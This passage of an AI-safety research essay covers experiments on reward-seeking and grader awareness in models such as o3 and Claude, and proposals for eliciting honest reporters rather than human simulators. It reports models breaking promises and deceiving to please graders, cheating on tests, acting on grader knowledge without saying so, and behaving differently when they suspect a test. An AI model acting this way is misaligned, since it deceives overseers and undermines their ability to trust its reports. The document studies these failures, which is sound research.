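Højmark and colleagues therefore gave two authorities opposite preferences. They finetuned one copy of a model on documents in which the grader *G* prefers feature *f* and another authority *D* prefers its opposite. A second copy got documents with the preferences reversed. Each copy trained on about 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words), half about each authority. If *R* is the rate at which a copy's code has feature *f*, the measure is:

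*Δ = logit R(G wants f, D wants not-f) − logit R(G wants not-f, D wants f)*

The logit of a rate *R* is *ln(R / (1 − R))*, the logarithm of its odds. A positive *Δ* means the model sides with the grader. The researchers use odds because a rate already close to 0% or 100% has little room to move, even if the model responds strongly.

### Models with known targets

To check the measure, Højmark and colleagues trained one version of gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. For each version, they collected cases in which the model had acted as that authority wished, rewrote the reasoning so that pleasing the authority looked like the model's own goal, and finetuned the model on the result.

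On short Python problems, the measure identified the right authority every time. For example, in the test of the grader against users, the version trained to please the grader used comprehensions at rates that differed by 81 percentage points between the two sets of documents.

On three other kinds of coding task, the version trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. The unmodified model already leaned that way, and this version had learned its target least firmly. Its scores were nonetheless closer to the user side than the unmodified model's, so the measure seems more reliable for comparing two versions of a model than for judging whom a model serves from one score near zero.

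### During o3's training

The main experiment used four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a reinforcement learning run for OpenAI's o3. The run focused on capabilities and included no safety training, so the results don't describe the publicly released o3. The researchers finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, covering three style features, six pairs of authorities and both directions of preference. They included European Union law among the authorities as a control, since it should matter little to a coding model.

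On average across 14 coding evaluations, the models increasingly sided with the grader as training went on, whichever authority opposed it. When two other authorities conflicted, such as users and leadership, the models' preference between the two changed little, so later checkpoints had probably not just become more responsive to documents of any kind. The increase was clear on short Python problems and on a task about promises, but uncertain on ordinary agentic programming and on coding tasks that included a moral dilemma.

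The researchers then tested honesty instead of coding style. In the promise task, a supervisor makes the model promise not to use a certain file-editing tool, and the model can finish its work only by breaking the promise. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a leadership that wants honesty. The other set swapped these preferences. The table gives the share of attempts in which the model broke its promise, with the gap also given in log-odds.

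| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

Swapping the preferences roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise at the earlier checkpoint and multiplied them by nearly 70 at the late one. The pattern was similar in a second task, in which the model faces bad consequences unless it falsifies regulatory reports.

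Learning that the grader rewards honesty changed the late checkpoint's behavior. The documents didn't teach it to break promises, because it had done so about as often before reading any. At the earlier checkpoint, both sets of documents made broken promises much rarer, probably because they repeatedly discuss honesty. This makes it harder to compare each rate with its starting point, but since both sets discuss honesty, it doesn't explain why the gap between them is so much larger at the late checkpoint.

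The models sometimes reasoned about the grader openly. In one selected transcript, the late checkpoint recalled the leadership's rule against deception, considered whether the grader would pass an honest failure, and decided to break the promise. On a separate set of evaluations designed to bring out reward-seeking, the earliest and latest checkpoints wrote about graders in 30–32% of transcripts and took a final action aimed at the grader in 39–42%, so someone who read only the written reasoning would miss some of the behavior.

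Every checkpoint got the same documents, so each had access to the same facts about the grader. The experiment is therefore better evidence about how much a model uses such facts than about how many it picks up during training. Højmark and colleagues considered whether later checkpoints might absorb the documents better, or recall them more often because they reason for longer, and concluded that neither explains the increase. The evidence comes from one training run of one model, mostly on short tasks. Interpreting it also requires assuming that the grader in the documents matches whatever concept of a grader the model already had, which is a small ontology mismatch problem.

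### Cheating on tests and seeking reward

A model that cheats on its tests doesn't necessarily represent a grader. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-hacking, which means getting a high reward through actions the designers didn't intend, from reward-seeking. The standard example of reward-hacking is a game-playing agent that spins its boat in circles for points, with no concept of what scores it. A model can also seek reward without hacking, as when it considers cheating but solves the task properly only because it expects that a grader would probably catch it.

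Even so, training that rewards cheating seems to increase reward-seeking. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, used reinforcement learning to train two open models on programming tasks until they learned to cheat on the tests. Højmark and colleagues compared these models with the originals on short Python problems. When the grader's preference switched from loops to comprehensions, the original gpt-oss-120b shifted 33 percentage points toward the grader's preference, averaged over three opposing authorities. The version that had learned to cheat shifted 86 points. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the shift grew from 2 to 15 points.

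The documents never mentioned cheating on tests, so a narrow trick for passing tests wouldn't explain why the models began to follow a grader's preferences about loops. The effect may be smaller in Kimi partly because the documents were all about OpenAI. Redwood had also noticed before these measurements that gpt-oss-120b picked up reward-seeking faster than Kimi did.

Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji found no such increase in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after this kind of training. A single failed replication on a different model is hard to weigh. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training recipe many times before the method worked reliably, and they warn that a null result on a new model could mean either that the model doesn't seek reward or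 that it didn't learn from the documents. The o3 result could also be particular to that run. Repeating the experiment on several models with different amounts and kinds of reinforcement learning would help decide between these explanations.

### Grader awareness inside Claude

Højmark and colleagues report that, according to Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads the model's activations found signs of grader awareness in around 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt didn't mention grading and the model never wrote about it. The card also reports that in roughly 0.1% of training episodes, the model speculated about satisfying a grader in ways that departed from the task's stated intent. So most of this awareness probably didn't come with a plan to please the grader at the task's expense.

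Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one set of weights, distinguishes two kinds of grader awareness. Awareness is *nominal* when the model's activations only represent that a grader exists, and *exploitative* when they suggest that the model is considering how the grader will interpret its actions. Anthropic studied a different version of the model from the one it released, and cautions that the final model could give significantly different results.

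The main tool was a natural language autoencoder, which describes activations in words. For each coding episode, the researchers used it to describe activations from 50 random points in the model's own output. A Claude model then classified the episode using these descriptions, the nearby text and a summary of the training environment.

Anthropic had already sorted its coding environments by how easily a model could exploit a language-model grader. Both kinds of awareness were considerably more common in the high-risk environments, and exploitative awareness occurred almost nowhere else. Most of the awareness the researchers found was nominal, and the model almost never put either kind into words.

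These labels may be wrong, since the descriptions can contain made-up details and the classifying model could have read too much into an episode because it knew what kind of environment the episode came from. Anthropic therefore ran a separate check with probes. To build each probe, the researchers recorded activations at the end of the phrase "The Assistant is writing code:" and at the end of a longer version that mentions a training episode and grading, then took the difference to get a direction. They then measured how closely activations from real episodes aligned with that direction.

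Activations from high-risk environments matched the grading directions better than those from low-risk ones. Within the high-risk group, the match was better in episodes that the other method had classified as grader-aware. This supports the classifications, although a direction made from these phrases could partly represent "training episode" rather than "grader". Anthropic also tried to find grader awareness with sparse autoencoders, which break activations down into many separate features, but failed. It suspects that the concept is too complex for the features it had, or that its way of interpreting them was inadequate.

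Both nominal and exploitative awareness grew during training, mainly in the high-risk environments, and nominal awareness grew more. A monitor that read only the model's written reasoning also found an increase, but flagged far fewer episodes.

To find out whether the representation affects behavior, the researchers pushed activations away from three grader-related directions while the model worked in high-risk environments. As a control, they used a direction made from two sentences about a train. They had noticed three habits in the model that graders seemed to encourage: flagging minor decisions as judgment calls, advertising its own good conduct, and announcing that it was following the user's instructions. All three habits became less common when the researchers steered away from the grader-related directions. The model's reward for behavior also fell, most of all with the most narrowly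 targeted direction.

The drop in reward is the best evidence here that a frontier model uses something like an overseer model of its particular graders. But a model could earn the reward without predicting any verdicts if it had learned only that this style suits episodes that look graded. Removing its sense of being graded would then remove the style. To meet the standard proposed earlier for Team A and Team B, researchers would have to change the grader the model represents from one that likes hedging to one that dislikes it, and see whether the model's choices reversed.

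Suppressing grader awareness mainly affected how the model presented its work and had little influence on the overall content of its solutions. Anthropic saw no serious increase in misaligned behavior from the suppression. It did not test whether increasing grader awareness would lead to more exploitative behavior.

The model showed little grader awareness in transcripts of real use inside the company, so a habit that depends on that awareness may fade once training ends. But when Anthropic rewrote training prompts to look more like real use, the three habits became less common while grader awareness fell only modestly, so other features of the training prompts must also contribute to the habits.

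### Expecting a test and knowing what passes

Evaluation awareness means recognizing that a situation is, or may be, a test. This is different from knowing what evaluators want or approve of, and a model can have either without the other. A reward model, for example, predicts people's ratings without needing to recognize whether it is being evaluated itself.

Evaluation awareness and modeling the grader often occur together. In one simulated scenario, Mythos 5 found a prescription for warfarin, a blood thinner, at ten times the normal dose. The pharmacy system was about to dispense it automatically, with no pharmacist on duty. The model showed evaluation awareness when it called this "a classic agentic safety test" in its reasoning. It then drew on knowledge of what a grader will approve to infer that the evaluators probably wanted it to notice the danger and alert someone without exceeding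 its authority.

In another case, someone had inserted the opening of a harmful document as the start of the model's answer. The model wrote a little more, then declined to go on. Descriptions of its activations repeatedly mentioned a test, though its text didn't. Anthropic couldn't determine whether the model's apparent suspicion that it was being tested had contributed to the refusal.

Anthropic measured evaluation awareness in simulated audits of Mythos 5 by using probes, examining descriptions of activations, and asking the model afterward how likely it was that the conversation had been a test. All three methods found high rates of awareness. The rates were lowest in audits based on real coding sessions. The probes found little difference between those audits and real use, but the other two methods still found a marked difference. The three methods agreed only weakly with one another,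 and asking the model about testing may itself make it suspicious.

In a reporter, knowledge of what a labeler will approve is a greater concern than evaluation awareness, because a human simulator can give misleading answers without detecting that it is being tested. Evaluation awareness would matter for a reporter that answers honestly only when it predicts that someone will check. A test built to detect one of these failures could easily miss the other.

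### From agents' actions to reporters' answers

Reinforcement learning can leave a network with a usable representation of its grader, and the o3 run suggests that more training can increase that representation's influence. This would reduce the number of bits of the labeler model that a copying reporter has to supply. The stored model might also be easier for the reporter to use, because the network already uses it to choose outputs. The advantage depends on how similar the grader is to the reporter's labelers. A detailed model of a program that runs software tests helps little in predicting what a person will conclude from a doctored video.

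An agent that acts to please its grader can still represent the facts accurately. In the transcript about the broken promise, the late o3 checkpoint described its own plan as deception. In one coding episode, Mythos 5 matched its work to a reference solution and presented the choice as ordinary engineering, but descriptions of its activations suggested that it was representing this explanation as a justification made for the grader. In both cases, an honest reporter would have had something to translate. Similarly, probes on quirky models could often recover the correct answer while the model gave Bob's.

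How a reporter is trained also matters. A chatbot that answers questions about its own work, and earns a reward when people like the answers, is its own reporter, so the pressure that Højmark and colleagues measured applies to it directly. A small reporter that learns from a fixed set of labels takes no actions and can't influence what the labelers see. It becomes a human simulator only if copying the labelers fits the labels better or is easier to learn, and evidence that agents seek reward doesn't show whether either is true.

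The contrastive method could test it, though. Suppose a vault predictor handles text as well as video. Researchers could finetune one copy on documents in which the labelers treat any scratch as proof that the diamond was swapped, and a second copy on documents in which they ignore scratches. They would then train a reporter on each copy with identical, correct labels, using only clips without scratches, and ask each reporter whether the original diamond is still there when it has a new scratch. A direct translator would answer "yes" with both copies, so the gap would be zero. A human simulator that drew on the predictor's knowledge would answer "no" with the first copy and "yes" with the second.

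This experiment would come closer than the earlier vault experiment to testing what a predictor learns about people from ordinary text, because the documents would describe the labelers' standards without giving verdicts on clips. A gap of zero would be informative only if the researchers had first confirmed that each copy could predict how its labelers would judge a scratched diamond.

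## Proposals to hide, remove or use the overseer model

If a predictor's knowledge of labelers makes them easier to copy, designers could try to keep that knowledge out of the predictor, stop the reporter from using it, or arrange training so that it helps the honest reporter.

### The case for systems that don't model people

Kumar and Garrabrant (2019), in *Thoughts on Human Models*, asked researchers to work on AI systems that model people as little as possible. In their main example, a system designs a mass transit network for a new city. Engineers first run the system on invented cities, and its designs look sensible and come with persuasive evidence. If the system knows little about people, the designs probably look good because they are good. If it models people well, it may have found designs that suit the reviewers' habits better than they meet the city's needs.

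Suppose, as a made-up example, that 20 of every 100 designs are good and reviewers approve all 20. If they also approve 5% of the bad designs, they approve 24 in all, and 83% of those are good. If the system has learned what reviewers overlook, and the reviewers therefore approve half of the bad designs, they approve 60 in all, and only a third of those are good.

Kumar and Garrabrant want what they call an independent audit, in which the system's outputs share little information with the judgment people use to check them. They compare a system that models its reviewers to a student who prepares from past exams instead of studying the subject. Leaving out the human model doesn't make an audit fully independent, because engineers who keep revising a system until it passes may also end up with one that fools them. But engineers revise a system far less often than training adjusts it, so their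 revisions put less pressure on it to fool them.

The argument also applies to reporters. When people check a reporter on clips they can judge, a human simulator passes as easily as a direct translator. Passing this check is better evidence of honesty if the predictor contains little that would help a reporter imitate the people who check its answers.

Kumar and Garrabrant acknowledge that models of humans are hard to avoid. A transit network is for people, and even an abstract puzzle reveals something about its designer. They expect a system trained in a computer-generated world to learn much less about people than one trained on human text and video.

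In 2021, Garrabrant debated the idea with Rohin Shah, a researcher at DeepMind. Avoiding human models also means giving up useful oversight. People can grade only a system's results, or they can also grade how it reached them. Grading the reasoning may catch a dangerous method that produces good results, but it also gives the system more information about the graders. Shah guessed that it might give a physics system ten times as much information about people, but a marketing system only about 1% more. Without this feedback, a system has to discover for itself how to reason, and people may find its methods hard to understand.

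Garrabrant's main concern by then was monitoring. A monitor can more easily distinguish thinking about physics from thinking about people than harmless thinking about people from plans to manipulate them, so a ban on all human modeling would be easier to enforce. Shah thought such a ban might work for systems somewhat more capable than people, but that a far more capable system could quickly learn about people once it had a reason to. Both thought a plan that avoided human models was unlikely to succeed. Garrabrant still wanted more research on it because so few people were working on it, while Shah preferred to improve oversight.

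### What hiding leaves behind

Also in 2021, Christiano considered hiding as a way to get an honest reporter. If the predictor contained no information about people, a human simulator would have nothing to reuse. Hiding might not have to be complete, since on the earlier illustrative figures the honest reporter is shorter than the human simulator when only a fifth of the labeler model is missing.

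But Christiano expected information about people to leak through the things they make, which reveal how they think and which concepts come naturally to them. A camera pointed at a pedestal, for example, suggests what the vault's owners care about. A copying reporter might be able to use such hints when an honest one can't, and training could then produce something between the two.

Hiding people from the predictor doesn't prevent a reporter from learning a person's world model, because the labels also leak information about it. *Answering questions honestly given world model mismatches* sets out Christiano's formal version of the problem, in which an idealized person answers questions from a world model. Enough of these answers reveal the model, so a reporter facing a severe ontology mismatch could learn it from the labels alone.

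Designers would also need a way to check that the information is gone. They could train the predictor against an adversary, a second network that tries to extract the forbidden facts from the predictor's activations. This works for hiding a random number, because the designers can draw a new one each time and the adversary can learn it only from the predictor. Facts about people are the same in every training run, so the adversary can learn them and answer without using the predictor's activations. If the designers prevent this by limiting the adversary's time or computing power, the predictor may store the facts in a form that the adversary can't read.

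Christiano worried more broadly that safety would depend on keeping a fixed set of facts secret from a system that keeps getting better at inferring them. He was more hopeful about making the labeling process hard to predict by having other AI systems take part in it. He compared this to keeping a key secret rather than hiding how the lock works. He preferred methods that would work even if the predictor understood people and the training process well, and would return to hiding facts from it only if other approaches failed.

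### What filtering has removed so far

The most direct way to hide something from a language model is to leave it out of the training data. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tried this with medicine. They used a classifier to mark medical tokens and excluded those tokens from the training loss. In a stricter version, they also replaced each one with a placeholder so that the model never saw it. With the stricter filter, their largest model (1.8 billion parameters) predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. Removing whole documents was much less effective, equivalent to training with about one-thirtieth of the compute. Filtered models scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions but did not get noticeably worse at biology.

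Filtering is also harder to reverse than unlearning, which tries to delete knowledge from a finished model. Rathi and Radford found it ten times as robust as a leading unlearning method against fine-tuning meant to restore the medical knowledge. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out text related to biological threats, and their stricter filter discarded about 8% of the documents. Their 6.9-billion-parameter models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about the removed subject.

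That resistance is relevant because a reporter's labels are examples of how labelers judge, so training the reporter resembles fine-tuning on the hidden subject. But a labeler's habits may be much easier to learn than virology. If she believes whatever the camera shows, a few thousand labels might teach a reporter to rely on the camera too. O'Brien and colleagues also found that their filtered models could still use dangerous information when it appeared in the prompt. A predictor that had never learned about its labelers could likewise use their instructions if its input included them.

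In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) filtered out discussion of AI, a subject closer to oversight. Their blocklist flagged 9.3% of the pretraining data. In scenarios where an AI assistant must choose between an aligned and a misaligned action, the filtered model chose the misaligned action 31% of the time, compared with 45% for the unfiltered model. Keeping all the data and adding invented documents about well-behaved AI systems lowered the rate to 9%. The filter presumably removed some text about how people test and grade AI systems, but these scores don't measure how well a model can predict its graders.

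None of these three experiments tried to remove knowledge of overseers, which would be harder because people express judgments in almost every kind of text, whereas medicine and virology have distinctive vocabularies. *Position* (2026), which warns that safety methods could also serve censors, notes that keyword filters suit specific facts and events, while filters based on language models can remove more abstract concepts or viewpoints. Even a good filter will miss some fragments, and these can be enough for a model to learn what the filter was meant to remove. Rathi and Radford recall that GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, learned basic French from short phrases scattered through English documents.

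Removing knowledge of people from a trained model may damage other abilities. *Sensitivity Meets Sparsity* (2025) found a very small set of parameters that strongly affect how language models reason about other people's beliefs. In models that encode word order in a common way, disturbing those parameters also weakened their understanding of language. An honest reporter would need that understanding to interpret questions, so removing it could harm honest answers more than copied ones.

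A company could more realistically hide information about its own labelers by keeping their instructions, their past labels and any discussion of their blind spots out of the model's training data. The model would still know how people in general make judgments, so a reporter could imitate a typical viewer, but the reporter would have to learn this team's unusual mistakes from the labels it is trained on. The company could do this by filtering data by source, and wouldn't need a classifier that recognizes human judgment in general.

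### Penalizing reporters that help predict people

Several entrants to the Alignment Research Center's 2022 contest instead proposed leaving the predictor unchanged and looking for signs of the overseer model in the reporter. A reporter that simulates a human has to do much of the same reasoning as a person, so its activations should help a second model predict what people will do. One version of the proposal trains a second model on the reporter's activations and penalizes the reporter if the predictions are good. Another measures how much the reporter must change before it predicts people well.

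The penalty must not apply to good answers just because people agree with them, so the entrants had to find something about people that an honest reporter does not need to compute. One option was to predict how people answer questions they are unsure about, which the designers leave out of the reporter's training data. Another was to predict how uncertain people say they are.

The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a scrambled human simulator. Programmers can write software that works normally but is extremely hard to reverse-engineer or adapt for another purpose, and many cryptographers think very strong versions of this are possible. A scrambled simulator would still tell people what they expect to hear, but its activations would be useless to the model that looks for signs of human reasoning. If the simulator takes 1,000 bits and the scrambling takes 3,000 (an invented figure),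 the total of 4,000 is still well below the honest reporter's 10,000. Training would favor the scrambled version because it avoids the penalty, even if the reporter had no intention of concealing anything.

One entrant proposed training a separate human simulator, then a detector that tries to predict the simulator's activations from the reporter's. The entrant argued that a reporter's answers can easily conceal information the reporter has, but that running a simulation on real inputs without leaving traces would be harder. That may be true of the networks engineers train today, but the Alignment Research Center wanted a method that works in the worst case, and gave proposals of this kind only honorable mentions.

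### Compressing the predictor's state

Another proposal, which won prizes, puts a bottleneck between the predictor and the reporter. A compressor turns the predictor's state into a short code *Z* that contains enough information to answer a large set of questions *S*. Another model tries to reconstruct the video from *Z*, and training penalizes the compressor when the reconstruction succeeds. A reporter that sees only *Z* should then have trouble working out what a person watching the video would believe.

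The compressor can defeat this by simulating the person itself. It could work out the probability that someone who saw the video would assign to each combination of answers to *S*, then give the most likely combinations the shortest codes. The code would contain little beyond those answers, so nobody could recover the video's other details from it, and the answers would repeat the person's mistakes. This code would even be shorter than an honest one, because it could discard everything in the predictor's state that means nothing to people.

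The Alignment Research Center wasn't sure that this counterexample is computationally feasible. The most obvious compressor has to go through every possible world, and the bottleneck seems to make a dishonest reporter's job harder. The center expected the best practical compressor to translate honestly in some places and imitate people in others. A stored overseer model would probably shift that balance toward imitation, since the compressor could use it to estimate what people believe.

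### Making the human model pay for the translator

Christiano's two-headed proposal from 2021 is meant to use the overseer model to make honesty easier to learn. It attaches two output heads to one world model. The honest head translates the world model's state into an answer, and the copying head gives the answer a labeler would give. The two heads should agree on training questions that labelers answer correctly.

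With the world model at *N* bits and the heads at 10,000 and 1,000, as before, learning both heads in the ordinary way would take *N* + 11,000 bits, more than either alone. Christiano therefore splits training into two stages:

1. Learn both heads and half of the world model, leaving out everything about how people answer questions.
2. Fill in the rest of the world model, including the people, and accept only versions in which the two heads agree on the training questions.

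Requiring agreement provides information about the people. If only one candidate in 1,024 meets a condition, then knowing that the right candidate meets it saves ten bits, because 1,024 is 2^10. Most of the candidate people in the second stage would use words wrongly, so their answers wouldn't match the honest head's. If only one in 2^10,000 uses language correctly, the condition saves 10,000 bits that the learner would otherwise spend on describing how people talk. The total is:

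*(N/2 + 11,000) + (N/2 − 10,000) = N + 1,000*

This equals the description length of a copying system alone. An ordinary honest system describes language twice, once in its translator and once in its model of people. Here, the model of people reuses the translator's description.

A tie isn't enough, so Christiano adds a second, quicker labeling process, in which one person answers the question. The careful process, mentioned earlier, uses recordings and AI assistants and takes 2,000 bits to copy. The two heads must agree on a small set of questions that the quick process gets right. The main head, which supplies the system's answers, must also fit a larger set that includes some of the quick process's mistakes, corrected by the careful process.

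Copying the quick process no longer works for the main head, because it would reproduce the mistakes. The table shows how many bits each remaining combination needs beyond *N*.

| Main head | Second head | Cost of both heads | Saved by agreement | Net cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Honest** | **Copies the quick process** | **11,000** | **10,000** | **1,000** |
| Honest | Copies the careful process | 12,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |
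| Honest | Honest | 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 |
| Copies the careful process | Copies the quick process | At least 2,000 | Under 1,000 | Over 1,000 |
| Copies the careful process | Copies the careful process | 2,000 | 0 | 2,000 |
| Copies the careful process | Honest | 12,000 | 10,000 | 2,000 |

The combination that needs the fewest resources has an honest main head. It would also help detect deception, because the two heads should give different answers on a new clip that would fool a labeler.

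The result depends on several assumptions that Christiano called "somewhat-heroic". For example, copying the careful process and copying the quick one must agree so readily that requiring agreement saves fewer than 1,000 bits. Correct language must also be as rare among the candidate people as among candidate translators. If one candidate person in 2^6,000 used language correctly, agreement would save only 6,000 bits. The combination with the honest main head would then need 5,000 bits, more than copying the careful process would.

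### Objections to the two-headed proposal

Hubinger, who worked on the proposal with Christiano, described further problems in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. One is that the calculation assumes the learner can put the model of people in the second stage and everything else it needs in the first without using extra bits. Keeping the stages apart would take extra bits on measures of simplicity that favor spreading a computation over all the parameters.

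A more serious problem is that a copying system can use the same method. It could leave its whole world model for the second stage and accept only versions that are logically consistent, or that can predict one part of each training input from another. These conditions save bits on the whole world model, not just on the part that describes people. Designers could add them to the honest system too, but if the conditions already determine much of how people talk, agreement between the heads would save far less than 10,000 bits. Hubinger thought the version that predicts training inputs was probably the most damaging to the original proposal.

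Hubinger then tried requiring agreement on all possible inputs instead of only the training data. People can't answer every possible question correctly, so this version has to test whether a person would understand the question. But the learner could fill the second stage with people who understand nothing. The test would then exclude every question, and the heads would never have to agree. Hubinger named this the "rocks for brains" problem and thought it basically fatal to the revised version. People who understand nothing couldn't produce the real labels, but they meet the agreement condition so easily that the condition no longer saves the bits the honest head needs.

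The learner could also save bits by modeling people as avoiding situations in which their behavior is hard to predict. For example, predicting what someone would say after living for a million years is complicated, so a model in which nobody chooses to live that long could be simpler. The training data would never contradict that model.

Hubinger suggested requiring agreement only on a large set of basic factual questions, specified without reference to a human model. In *A naive alignment strategy and optimism about generalization*, Christiano concluded that the algorithm had probably failed, but he remained fairly optimistic that some approach could handle both label errors and reuse of the human model.

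### Other ways to use a model of people

Another entry in the Alignment Research Center's contest would have the predictor hand part of its work to a second AI system that reasons with human concepts. The reporter would translate the predictor's state for this assistant and translate the results back. A human simulator would gain nothing from this, because it would already have done the assistant's reasoning to write the description. But another kind of dishonest reporter could get useful work from the assistant. It might describe an imaginary computer in the corner of the vault whose output determines what happens next. To predict the next event, the assistant would have to do the computer's calculation, which could be one the predictor needed for something else.

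Designers could also train a reporter on a series of increasingly careful judgments, *H(1)*, *H(2)*, ..., *H(N)*, in the hope that it would extend the series to the truth. The reporter might instead learn to imitate some judge *H(M)* who is more careful than any in the training data but still misses some kinds of tampering. Labeling each judgment with its number prevents the reporter from learning a single judge, but nobody knows what a reporter would do when given a number higher than that of any real judging process.

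Rewarding answers that help people predict the rest of the video would favor a human simulator, which reports what someone would believe after seeing the whole video. Anyone who reasons from that belief will predict the video well, even if the video shows a diamond that is no longer there.

### Crediting feedback to what the evaluator believed

In *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, Lang and Forré (2025) use an overseer model to interpret feedback rather than to produce answers. They begin with an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand only hovered between the camera and the ball, and evaluators approved because they thought it had grasped the ball. Ordinary training rewards the hovering, but if the designers know what the evaluators believed, they can credit the approval to grasping instead.

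The theory describes each outcome by a list of features. Let *λᵢ* be how strongly feature *i* is really present, *εᵢ* how strongly the evaluator believes it is present, and *rᵢ* how much she likes it. Then:

- value of the outcome = *Σ λᵢ · rᵢ*
- her feedback = *Σ εᵢ · rᵢ*

Suppose she gives +1 to a clip in which the hand is only hovering, because she wrongly believes it has grasped the ball. Grasping the ball is then worth +1 to her. She gives −1 to a second clip in which she believes the hand has grasped the ball and knocked over a cup, so knocking over a cup is worth −2. In the first clip the hand neither grasps the ball nor knocks over a cup, so the clip's value is 0, although she gave it +1.

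Feedback sometimes leaves the evaluator's values ambiguous. If no camera shows the underside of the ball, she may never believe it is scratched, and then her feedback can't show how much she minds scratches. Lang and Forré call a belief model complete when it leaves no such ambiguity. One sufficient condition is that the linear span of her beliefs across all the clips contains every combination of features that can occur.

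Lang and Forré show that an exact model of an evaluator's beliefs isn't necessary, which matters because nobody can list all of her concepts. A more flexible model can replace it if the flexible model is complete and can represent every pair of values and feedback that the exact one allows. It can represent them all if a linear translation exists from its features to the evaluator's that also fits her beliefs about what she saw. Lang and Forré tentatively suggest building such a model from a large pretrained network, whose internal features may be close enough to human concepts. The work is theoretical and uses toy examples.

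In the SmartVault example, if an evaluator approved a doctored video, the method would credit the approval to keeping the diamond safe, which is what the evaluator wanted. This could prevent mistaken approvals from teaching the system to fool people. But calculating the value of a new plan also requires determining whether the diamond would really be there, so the method still needs something that does a direct translator's job.

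### Which proposals could work on models trained on text

Most current language models, and many robotics models built on them, have already learned a lot about people. The table compares the proposals by what they require of the overseer model and whether they could apply to a model that already has this knowledge.

| Proposal | What it assumes about the overseer model | Could it apply to a model trained on human text? |
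|---|---|---|
| Hide people from the predictor | The predictor can do without it, and a reporter can't cheaply rebuild it from the labels | Only to hide particular labelers |
| Penalize reporters that help predict people | A reporter that uses it leaves detectable traces | Yes, but an honest reporter that uses the same knowledge of language might also be penalized |
| Compress the predictor's state | A good compressor won't use it to imitate people | Yes, but the model already contains what the compressor needs for imitation |
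| Train two heads | Training can add it after the heads and check it for agreement | Not to a finished model, because its knowledge of people is already in place |
| Model evaluators' beliefs | It predicts what evaluators believe, even when they are wrong | Yes, if something else supplies the facts |

Hiding the overseer model suits predictors trained only on video or simulation, which usually contain the least information about people to begin with. Even with these predictors, a reporter may use a simple visual rule to reproduce the labelers' answers, as in the delivery-van example. The two-headed proposal requires a new procedure from the start of training, and Christiano left open how to make it efficient for large networks.

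As language models get better at predicting people, modeling evaluators' beliefs becomes more practical, while hiding and penalties become harder to enforce. In cases like the hovering robot hand, a belief model only has to predict mistakes caused by missing evidence, which may be easier than predicting the exam errors that models predict poorly. Researchers could test this by asking evaluators what they think happened in each clip and comparing their answers with the model's predictions and the simulator's record.
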